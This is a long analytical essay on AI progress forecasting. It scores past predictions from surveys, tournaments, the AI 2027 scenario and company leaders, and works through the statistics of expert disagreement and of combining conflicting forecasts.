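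This matters most for forecasts of runaway superintelligence, on which published researchers are already split. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, 299 people judged the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely. On a separate question, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within thirty.

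Company researchers may expect faster progress because they have seen more, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job building it. Company leaders' recent record gives some support to the idea that they are better informed. Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that over 18 months superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. However, when progress is unusually fast, the most optimistic group will look well informed even if it isn't.

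A survey could separate the two explanations by asking AI company staff for their forecasts when they accept the job and again a year later. If private evidence explains why staff forecast earlier dates than outsiders, their dates should move earlier during that year, and by more than outsiders' dates do. If the companies attract people who already expect rapid progress, most of the gap should be present in the first forecasts.

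## Scoring past forecasts against what happened

Knowing how someone's earlier forecasts turned out helps in deciding whether to rely on their forecast for the 2030s. People have published predictions of when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s, but most of the careful scoring covers forecasts made since 2022.

### A worked score

The Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, works for any event that either happens or doesn't. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings for its models during the year. Epoch AI later reviewed the answers. OpenAI raised all three of the ratings below.

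| Rating that OpenAI might raise | Median probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | (1 − 0.65)² = 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 |

The median forecasts scored 0.26 on average, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored, although two of the three were on the right side of 50%. Three related ratings from one company are far too few to show that the forecasters were bad, but they do show how much a single confident miss can worsen an average score.

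Judging a forecaster's score also requires baselines, usually a rule that assumes nothing will change and a rule that extends the recent trend. A forecaster who can't beat these has added nothing by thinking about the question, however good the score looks. Baselines matter for AI forecasts because many surveys ask about dramatic events that seldom happen, and anyone can score well on those by always predicting that they won't.

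### Twenty years away since 1965

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took 39 years to come true. On a generous reading, the theorem prediction came true in 1996, when a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Simon and Newell had written programs that proved theorems in logic, and they seem to have assumed that a machine that could do something so hard for people would soon do everything else people can.

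For *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is suspiciously convenient for predictors, who can interest people now and may have retired before anyone checks.

The finding has weaknesses. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like amateurs', but Katja Grace of AI Impacts traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and they accepted the correction. Their collection consists mostly of public statements, and people who expect AI in two hundred years have little reason to announce it, so the collection probably makes past opinion look more optimistic than it was. The clustering of predicted dates is also evidence about how people choose dates, and doesn't show that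 the next date will be wrong. For example, a 2012 prediction that AI was twenty years away meant 2032, which no longer looks foolish.

Like the pioneers, car companies and start-ups were overconfident. From about 2017 to 2022, they repeatedly promised cars that would soon drive themselves almost anywhere, and some of these companies have since closed their programmes.

### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

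The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tried to get experts and good forecasters to agree about AI and other risks. It ran from June to October 2022, ending just before ChatGPT appeared. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They forecast disasters as far ahead as 2100, along with dozens of smaller developments that could be checked sooner.

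The tournament had four stages. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. Each team wrote up its reasons.

It is difficult to pay people for accurate forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the money. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers therefore paid for three other things: accurate forecasts of intermediate events such as a small pandemic, arguments that persuaded other participants, and correct guesses of what other participants would say. The third method, called reciprocal scoring, assumes that the best way to guess what careful people will conclude is to work out the answer carefully yourself. This assumption is reasonable when everybody is well informed, but the method also rewards people for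 predicting a shared mistake.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | Experts in the relevant field |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster kills over 10% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left alive at some point before 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| The same, because of AI | 0.4% | 3% |
| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 9% |

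"Advanced AI" meant a system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn an old Atari game quickly. Only nine AI experts gave a date for it, and only five answered the Bostrom question. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar (2023) also found signs that people had not settled on an opinion. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

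*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in four months of argument neither the superforecasters nor the experts materially changed the other group's views, though both had a financial incentive to share their best arguments. The superforecasters did come closer to agreeing among themselves. Hadshar reports that the spread of their dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%.

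Karger and colleagues think forecasters looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when the outcome is too distant for anyone to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast. They support this by noting that those most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

Participants had more practical complaints. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, said he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and that organisers encouraged people to spread their attention over dozens of questions. He would rather have spent the time on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Others disliked debating through written comments, where a reply could take more than a week. One commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts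 and 19% for superforecasters. Because of these faults, the tournament can't show what a better debate would have achieved. But agreeing on when AGI would arrive would not alone have closed the gap. When the institute told superforecasters to assume AGI by 2070, their median probability of extinction caused by AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three written tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

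| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average Brier score, if each is the chance of AI doing at least this well | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Those scores look worse than they are, because the events in the first three rows were chosen after the results were known. Each event was AI doing at least as well as it actually did. Results would fall evenly across a perfectly calibrated forecaster's range of expectations, so that forecaster would average about 0.33 on such events, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Both groups still scored well above 0.33.

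AI's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad was the biggest surprise. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, experts had expected it in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems perfectly and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold-medal cutoff.

Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts expected faster progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected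 $4.50 and experts $3.50.

In both groups, the typical forecaster did only as well as two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

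### Forecasts for 2025

The 421 people who took the AI Digest survey made good benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025. They were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and its followers on X. Most had worked or studied in AI, though usually for five years or less. They were far more excited about AI than the tournament's participants, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% by 2040.

| Benchmark | Score at time of survey | Median forecast | Result |
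|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple office tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The second figure in two of the rows comes from OpenAI's model o3, announced while the survey was under way. Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, where they underestimated progress. From the few dozen written explanations, Epoch AI guesses that they hadn't extended the existing trend and had expected companies to hide good results on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench, having reasoned sensibly that companies train hard for that test.

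People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later. The later group scored slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The survey is a poor test of believers against sceptics because it included few real sceptics. 90% of respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so even the "long" timelines were short by most people's standards. Someone can also expect both late HLMI and fast-rising benchmarks. Ege Erdil did when he was arguing for timelines of several decades, because he thought benchmarks were a weaker sign of how close AGI was.

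The same people did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was already several months old. Starting from a more accurate $6.4 billion, even the threefold growth that the bolder respondents assumed would have brought revenue to only $19.2 billion. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

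### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

LEAP began in 2025, so only its nearest questions have answers. Most of those answers so far show the panel expecting too little.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey from late 2025 that asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed, about five years early. But the test had only 15 problems, so that lead came from solving just four more than earlier models. The best of those had each solved one, while GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that no other model had solved. Todd gives a higher figure of 53% for the end of 2025, so AI clearly improved faster than the median expert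 expected.

Todd, who sits on the panel, has published his forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Readers of the newsletter AI Digest, who had weaker credentials than the panel, were much closer on this question. More than half a year before Todd answered, they had forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

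The panel's median forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 already looked low in May, though METR has since changed its tasks and the forecasts might be hard to score strictly. Todd had predicted six hours, roughly double the panel's medians. He had also given a range for each of the five formal forecasts he could check. Three results fell within their ranges or seemed likely to, and the other two were much faster than his ranges allowed.

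Mathematics produced the largest errors. According to Todd, the median researcher in the December 2024 Expert Survey on Progress in AI expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced, computer-checked solution to one in September 2026. A forecaster whose median is 30 years away, and who considers each year until then equally likely, gives the event about a 3% chance of happening in the first 21 months. LEAP's experts were closer but still late, giving a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict rapid success, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

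Todd says his forecast was wrong because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. Many researchers probably made the same assumption, which was reasonable because the benchmark trends didn't show how wide that gap was.

### *AI 2027* at two-thirds speed

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most scenarios because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of the scenario's authors compared each of these with what happened and calculated a pace of progress, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026 and, with more data, gave a preliminary figure of 75% by July. They graded most of the scenario's descriptions as on schedule, including its account of office assistants that impress in demonstrations but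 handle real tasks badly.

The results varied widely from one measure to another:

- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, where the scenario had 85%. Even by the end of the year it was only 81%.
- Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

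For readers who remember the published graph, the lower figure for time horizons is the appropriate one. The headline figure also depends on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by type gives 58 to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors prefer the grouped version, which is less flattering to them. They scored their own predictions, but they have published the full list with the results.

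In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress, counted from April 2025, runs at 65% of the scenario's speed, that would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, the range would be about August 2027 to late 2028. The authors moved the 65% range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

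A single pace assumes that everything slows down together, which looked doubtful by November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, if METR's assessment of Anthropic is right, AI is speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted for five months later. That is far more than their own simulation had led them to expect. So the scenario was too fast on benchmarks in 2025, but it may have been too slow on its central claim, that AI would speed up AI research.

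The scenario's political predictions have fared worse. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that it predicted China would centralise its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from 2021, has a similar record. It correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. It also predicted a great surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological zones, neither of which happened. Nardo argues that politics will increasingly determine what happens to AI, so people who earned their reputation by extending technical trends will lose much of their advantage. That seems right, and it is a reason to check whether a forecaster's good record comes from technical or political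 questions.

### What company leaders said would happen

AI companies profit when investors expect rapid progress, so many people discount their leaders' predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to justify this. Of its five settled predictions by well-known people, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, but neither happened. Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce, but the site judged that they had not. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists, whose number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023.

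Todd judges company leaders less harshly, concluding that they were only slightly too optimistic. When they say something will happen in six months, he suggests expecting it in six to eighteen.

The two verdicts are compatible because the site marks a prediction wrong whether it comes true a few months late or never, while Todd considers how late it was. Hinton's prediction would fail by either standard, but Amodei's prediction about code shows the difference. AI was writing over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, so he was right about the direction and somewhat wrong about the date for his own company. He was further off about programmers worldwide.

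Five predictions chosen because they were high-profile are a poor sample, and the site uses AI models to check its verdicts. Todd doesn't list the leaders' predictions behind his summary, so his rule is an informed impression. The rule also can't be extended to long-range forecasts, because nobody knows whether a leader's "five years" should be read as five to fifteen.

The deadlines for the boldest claims have not yet passed. Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Musk expected AGI in 2025 or 2026, extending his earlier deadline by a year. Altman has named both 2030 and the end of Donald Trump's presidential term, in January 2029, for slightly different versions of the milestone. A leader who gives several dates is more likely to be right about one of them.

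### Where caution was right

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or total employment by now, and Todd says they were right. This doesn't help much in choosing between slow and fast forecasts for the 2030s, because most forecasters who expect fast progress also predicted this. In *AI 2027*, for example, mass unemployment comes only after superintelligence.

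AI revenue has beaten nearly every forecast, but it is still small relative to the world economy. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they had $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* put its leading company at $38 billion for September, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd, however, expected revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year and now thinks that may prove too high. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined $100 billion is less than a tenth of one per cent of world output, so they could triple their sales again without a noticeable change in growth figures.

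Forecasters have also overestimated things that one might expect to rise along with capability. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. This is evidence against the claim that people always underestimate AI. It also suggests that the forecasters misjudged how efficiently researchers would turn inputs such as computing power into better results.

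### How much a good record is worth

Counting the misses of 2025 and 2026 exaggerates the case for everyone moving their dates earlier, because many of the misses have the same cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Todd says many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Someone who guessed wrong about the trend would be wrong about mathematics, programming and time horizons at once. If the errors on 20 questions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the questions provide only about as much information as two independent ones, since 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9.

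The questions are also a biased sample of what people want to know. Organisers pick events that somebody can measure within a year or two. This favours tests with an answer key, which AI companies can most easily train their models on. No tournament has scored forecasts of whether AI can run a hospital department or keep a difficult client. Epoch AI quotes Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines, and more useful at the rate predicted by people with long ones. The revenue figures are evidence against the claim about usefulness, but revenue is a crude measure of it.

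Accuracy over 18 months is weak evidence of accuracy over ten years, because the two depend on different judgements. After 18 months, a time horizon that doubles every four months is nearly four times as long as one that doubles every seven, so it soon becomes clear who chose the better rate. A forecast for 2036 depends mostly on when that rate will change, and a correct guess about 2026 is no evidence of skill at predicting that change. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the questions settled so far and their estimates of long-run risk, so identifying the most accurate forecasters would not have shown which long-run estimate to believe.

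For forecasts of the next year or two, the record supports starting from the recent trend on any benchmark and departing from it only for a good reason. Forecasters have recently underestimated progress, but that doesn't justify raising a forecast for 2036 by some standard amount, because Simon's generation overestimated progress.

The tournament's next batch of questions comes due in 2030, but the results will only partly settle which group forecast better. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and AI experts gave 9%. If he has, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the experts 0.83, both very poor. If he hasn't, both groups will score below 0.01.

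## What expert disagreement proves, and how to combine conflicting forecasts

Experts who look at the same AI systems expect AGI at dates decades apart. Critics of forecasting often conclude that such forecasts are unreliable, which is partly right, and some short algebra shows how far the disagreement supports that conclusion.

A range of scenarios can reflect one person's uncertainty rather than disagreement between people. One person can give slow progress a 45% chance, work-disrupting AGI 35% and runaway superintelligence 20%, and be perfectly calibrated. The critics' argument works only if different people put most of their probability on different futures, as many forecasters in this field do.

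### What a wide spread proves

Suppose three experts expect AGI in 2028, 2040 and 2070. Their mean is 2046. If x is one expert's date, m is the mean and t is the true date, then each expert's error has two parts:

x − t = (x − m) + (m − t)

Now square both sides and average over the experts. The squaring produces a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − t), but it averages to zero because the experts' distances from their own mean cancel out. That leaves

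average squared error of the experts = squared error of their mean + variance of their forecasts

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Here the distances are −18, −6 and 24 years, their squares are 324, 36 and 576, and the variance is 312. The squared error of the mean forecast can't be negative, so we already know that the experts' average squared error is at least 312, whatever the true date of AGI is. Its square root, the typical individual error, is at least about 17.7 years.

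| AGI arrives in | Error of the mean | Average squared error of the experts | Typical individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 16 years | 256 + 312 = 568 | 23.8 years |
| 2040 | 6 years | 36 + 312 = 348 | 18.7 years |
| 2046 | 0 years | 0 + 312 = 312 | 17.7 years |
| 2090 | 44 years | 1,936 + 312 = 2,248 | 47.4 years |

Squaring gives large misses extra weight, but the result is similar without squaring. The plain average of the three misses is at least 14 years.

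A wide spread therefore proves that the average expert is unreliable about the date. It doesn't show whether the group's mean is accurate, since the mean could be exactly right or off by 44 years. One expert could also be exactly right, as the second is if AGI arrives in 2040, but we can't tell from the spread which one.

How much this matters depends on the question. All three experts expect AGI before 2075, so a young person who only wants to know whether it will arrive in their lifetime gets the same answer from each.

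Honest forecasts can still have large errors. In the spring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert's middle 50% range for AGI was 26 years wide, which on a bell curve means a typical error of about 19 years. An expert who gives that range already allows for an error about as large as the one the algebra proves. Wide disagreement is evidence of overconfidence only when experts give dates with narrow ranges around them.

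### When everyone agrees

A wide spread of forecasts guarantees large errors, but a narrow spread doesn't guarantee small ones, because the variance only sets a minimum for the typical error. The three AI Futures authors' August medians for the Automated Coder lay just over two years apart. That spread implies a typical error of at least 11 months, but gives almost no indication of whether they are wrong by one year or by twenty.

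Agreement is weak evidence when people make the same mistake. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recall in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that in 2022, experts predicted AI would win an Olympiad gold medal in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. AI won it in 2025, so the mean forecast was 7.5 years late. The squared error of that mean was about 56, and the variance of the two forecasts was about 6. The forecasts' average squared error is the sum of these, so disagreement accounted for about a tenth of it, and the rest was error common to both groups.

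Something similar probably happened with LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026. The median forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were within half an hour of one another, and all three soon looked too low.

The spread between forecasts measures only the errors that forecasters don't share. Suppose a large group of experts each has a typical error of 15 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9 because they read the same papers and extend the same trends. The shared part of the error is 15 × √0.9, or about 14 years, and the rest is 15 × √0.1, or about 5 years. Because the forecasts would typically fall within about 5 years of the group's average, an observer might expect the average to be off by a similar amount, when it would typically be off by about 14 years. Adding more experts of the same kind would hardly reduce that error, but adding someone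 who uses a different method might, even if that person is less accurate than the others.

### Each person's doubt and the differences between people

A set of forecasts can be spread out because each expert is unsure or because the experts differ. A formula called the law of total variance separates the two:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their mean forecasts

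Suppose one expert expects AI to assist in 10% of work hours in 2030, another expects 30%, and both think they could easily be wrong by 10 points. If we treat those 10 points as a standard deviation, each forecast has a variance of 100. Each forecast is also 10 points from the average of 20%, which adds another 100. The total variance is 200, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement. Two experts who both expected 20%, and thought they could easily be wrong by 14 points, would have nearly the same total without disagreeing. The experts who disagree might learn something from each other, while those who agree would need new evidence.

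Murphy and colleagues did this calculation for LEAP. They fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves into a "pooled" distribution. Across the questions that allowed it, 49% of the experts' total variance came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. Among members of the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%.

Disagreement often contributes more of the variance in forecasts for later dates. In forecasts of the share of work hours that AI will assist, it contributed 35% of the variance for 2025 and 47% for 2030, while the typical spread grew from 5.7 percentage points to 22. People widen their ranges for later years, but on this question their central forecasts moved apart even faster. For sales of AI-discovered drugs, however, the contribution from disagreement fell from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040.

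*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* uses a survey to examine whether people disagree about how fast AI will improve or about what fast improvement would do to the economy. In its example, one forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 40% chance and expects yearly growth of 8% if it happens and 2% otherwise, which averages 4.4%. A second gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% if it happens and 2.4% otherwise, which averages 2.8%. If the second forecaster adopted the first one's 40%, the second's average would rise to 3.8% and close about two-thirds of the gap, so the two disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve.

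Among the real experts in the survey, by contrast, 73% of the variance in forecasts of growth around 2050 came from each expert's own uncertainty and 27% from disagreement between experts. Nearly all of that disagreement was about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is contributed only 0.3% of the total variance. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement accounted for 52% of the variance, but it was again mostly about what would happen in a given scenario.

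This is good evidence that better forecasts of AI capability would not make economists agree. However, the 0.3% is small partly because respondents expected rapid progress to add little to growth. Suppose people's probabilities of rapid progress typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. Those differences move growth forecasts by only 0.15 points if rapid progress adds 1.5 points to growth, but by a full point if it adds 10. People who expect explosive growth therefore have good reason to argue about the pace of AI, and the survey included few of them.

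### The mean, the median and the log-odds

Somebody who has to act on conflicting forecasts may need to combine them into a single number. Suppose three experts give an event a 1%, 5% and 90% chance. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. A third method is to convert each probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), average those and convert the result back to a probability. The log-odds here are −4.60, −2.94 and 2.20. Their average is −1.78, which gives a combined probability of 14%.

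The reasons for choosing one method over another become clearer when one of the three answers changes.

| Method | 1%, 5%, 90% | 1%, 5%, 6% | 0.0001%, 5%, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 32% | 4% | 32% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average log-odds | 14% | 3% | 0.8% |

The median does not change when the highest forecast falls from 90% to 6%. This is useful if the 90% might be a typing error or a misread question, which can easily happen in a large survey, but it is a serious fault if the 90% comes from someone who has thought carefully about a danger the others have missed. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. If both groups are certain, the median probability of an explosion is zero, but the mean is 30%, which is high enough that nobody should board.

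The mean makes most sense when each expert has a different theory of how AI will develop and there is no good way to choose between them. It gives the same probability as picking an expert at random and believing that person. The error identity holds for probabilities too, so the Brier score of the mean, where lower is better, is never worse than the experts' average score. For forecasts of 1%, 5% and 90%, the mean's score is lower by the variance, 0.17. It scores 0.46 against the experts' average of 0.63 if the event happens, and 0.10 against 0.27 if it doesn't. Means also keep a set of probabilities adding up to 100%, which is why Murphy and colleagues used them for LEAP's questions about slow, moderate and rapid progress.

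However, the mean of several forecasts can be too close to 50%. Murphy and colleagues cite a proof that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a miscalibrated one. Suppose an event starts out as likely as not, and two analysts find independent pieces of evidence that each raise its odds to four to one. Both analysts forecast 80%, so the mean is also 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds to get sixteen to one, or about 94%. Some forecasters correct for this by pushing the average away from 50%. This correction is hard to justify for AI timelines, because most forecasters rely on much the same public evidence.

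Averaging log-odds gives more weight to very low and very high probabilities than averaging the probabilities themselves. If all the experts learn a new fact and agree on how strongly it counts, updating before combining their forecasts gives the same result as updating afterward. Averaging probabilities doesn't guarantee this. But the log-odds method relies on people meaning their extreme answers literally. In the last column of the table, one person's change from 1% to 0.0001% cuts the combined forecast from 14% to 0.8%, and an answer of exactly zero would cut it to zero whatever the others said. Few people can tell a chance of one in a hundred thousand from one in a million, so this method suits a small group that has checked its answers and is risky for a survey.

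For a rough forecast of whether AGI will arrive by some year, the mean of the experts' forecasts is probably the best default, with the median as a check. If the two differ a lot, a minority usually holds a very different view, and it is worth finding out why before settling on a number.

### Two clusters of dates

Combining dates is riskier than combining probabilities. Suppose half of a group expects AGI around 2031, give or take 3 years, and the other half expects it around 2061, give or take 8. The mean date is 2046. If both halves' forecasts follow bell curves, the combined chance that AGI arrives between 2041 and 2051 is only about 5%. A government that prepared for 2046 would be planning for a decade that almost everyone considers unlikely, and its preparations would be about fifteen years too late or too early, depending on which half is right.

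Published forecasts look somewhat like this. Metaculus's median in February 2026 was 2033, and the LEAP experts' median that spring was 2050. Different definitions explain part of the gap, and opinions vary widely within each group, so the clusters are less distinct than in the example. Even so, the midpoint, around 2041, would describe neither group. Reporting a probability for each period, such as before 2030, 2030 to 2035, 2035 to 2045 and later, is more useful because it keeps both clusters visible.

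Economic models can be even harder to combine. Averaging Acemoglu's tiny effect with Korinek's 18% annual growth gives about 9%, which neither economist's assumptions support. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the gap partly to disagreement about which jobs AI can automate. A forecaster should therefore estimate the probability of each set of assumptions and keep the two results separate.

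Some researchers would rather not reduce such disagreement to one probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance, not randomness, and illustrates the difference with a die known to have a star on at least one side and at most four. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6, which CSET calls "belief", and 4/6, which it calls "plausibility". Giving both numbers is more honest than giving one in the middle. But a person deciding whether to pay for a precaution still has to choose a probability in that range, so the method postpones the problem of combining forecasts but doesn't solve it.

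### Why the same evidence doesn't bring people together

As evidence about AI accumulates, forecasters who reason correctly can still move further apart at first if they began with different assumptions. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies a person's odds on a hypothesis by how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose one person starts by giving runaway progress a 1% chance and another gives it 50%. They then see several independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if runaway progress is coming as if it isn't. The first piece moves them to about 9% and 91%, which widens the gap between them from 49 to about 82 percentage points. After the third, they are at about 91% and 99.9%.

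| Pieces of evidence | Started at 1% | Started at 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 50% | 49 points |
| 1 | 9% | 91% | 82 points |
| 2 | 50% | 99% | 49 points |
| 3 | 91% | 99.9% | 9 points |

Both people's odds change by the same factor, yet the gap between their probabilities grows from 49 to 82 percentage points before it shrinks. Most real evidence about AI is weaker than this, so the wide gap can last for years.

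This calculation assumes that people agree on what the evidence means, but often they don't. Murphy and colleagues quote one LEAP expert who thought the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years. Another called the progress of the previous three years "qualitatively immense" and thought highly autonomous systems could follow. The two experts had different models of AI progress, and the same benchmark results were consistent with both.

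Disagreement also lasts when forecasters with rival models make the same predictions for the next few years, as the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams found at their workshop. One forecaster may expect a feedback loop to take off in 2029 while another expects progress to level off that year. If their forecasts for 2027 are identical, no result from 2027 can show which of them is right.

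LEAP's data suggest that private information and incentives, the explanations outsiders mention most, account for less of the experts' disagreement than one would think. Both affect company staff, and critics have incentives too, since doubt can win readers. But when Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers on questions about AI progress, they found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about 20. So most of the disagreement was between members of the same profession. However, the groups were small, and only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading companies, where the private information would be.

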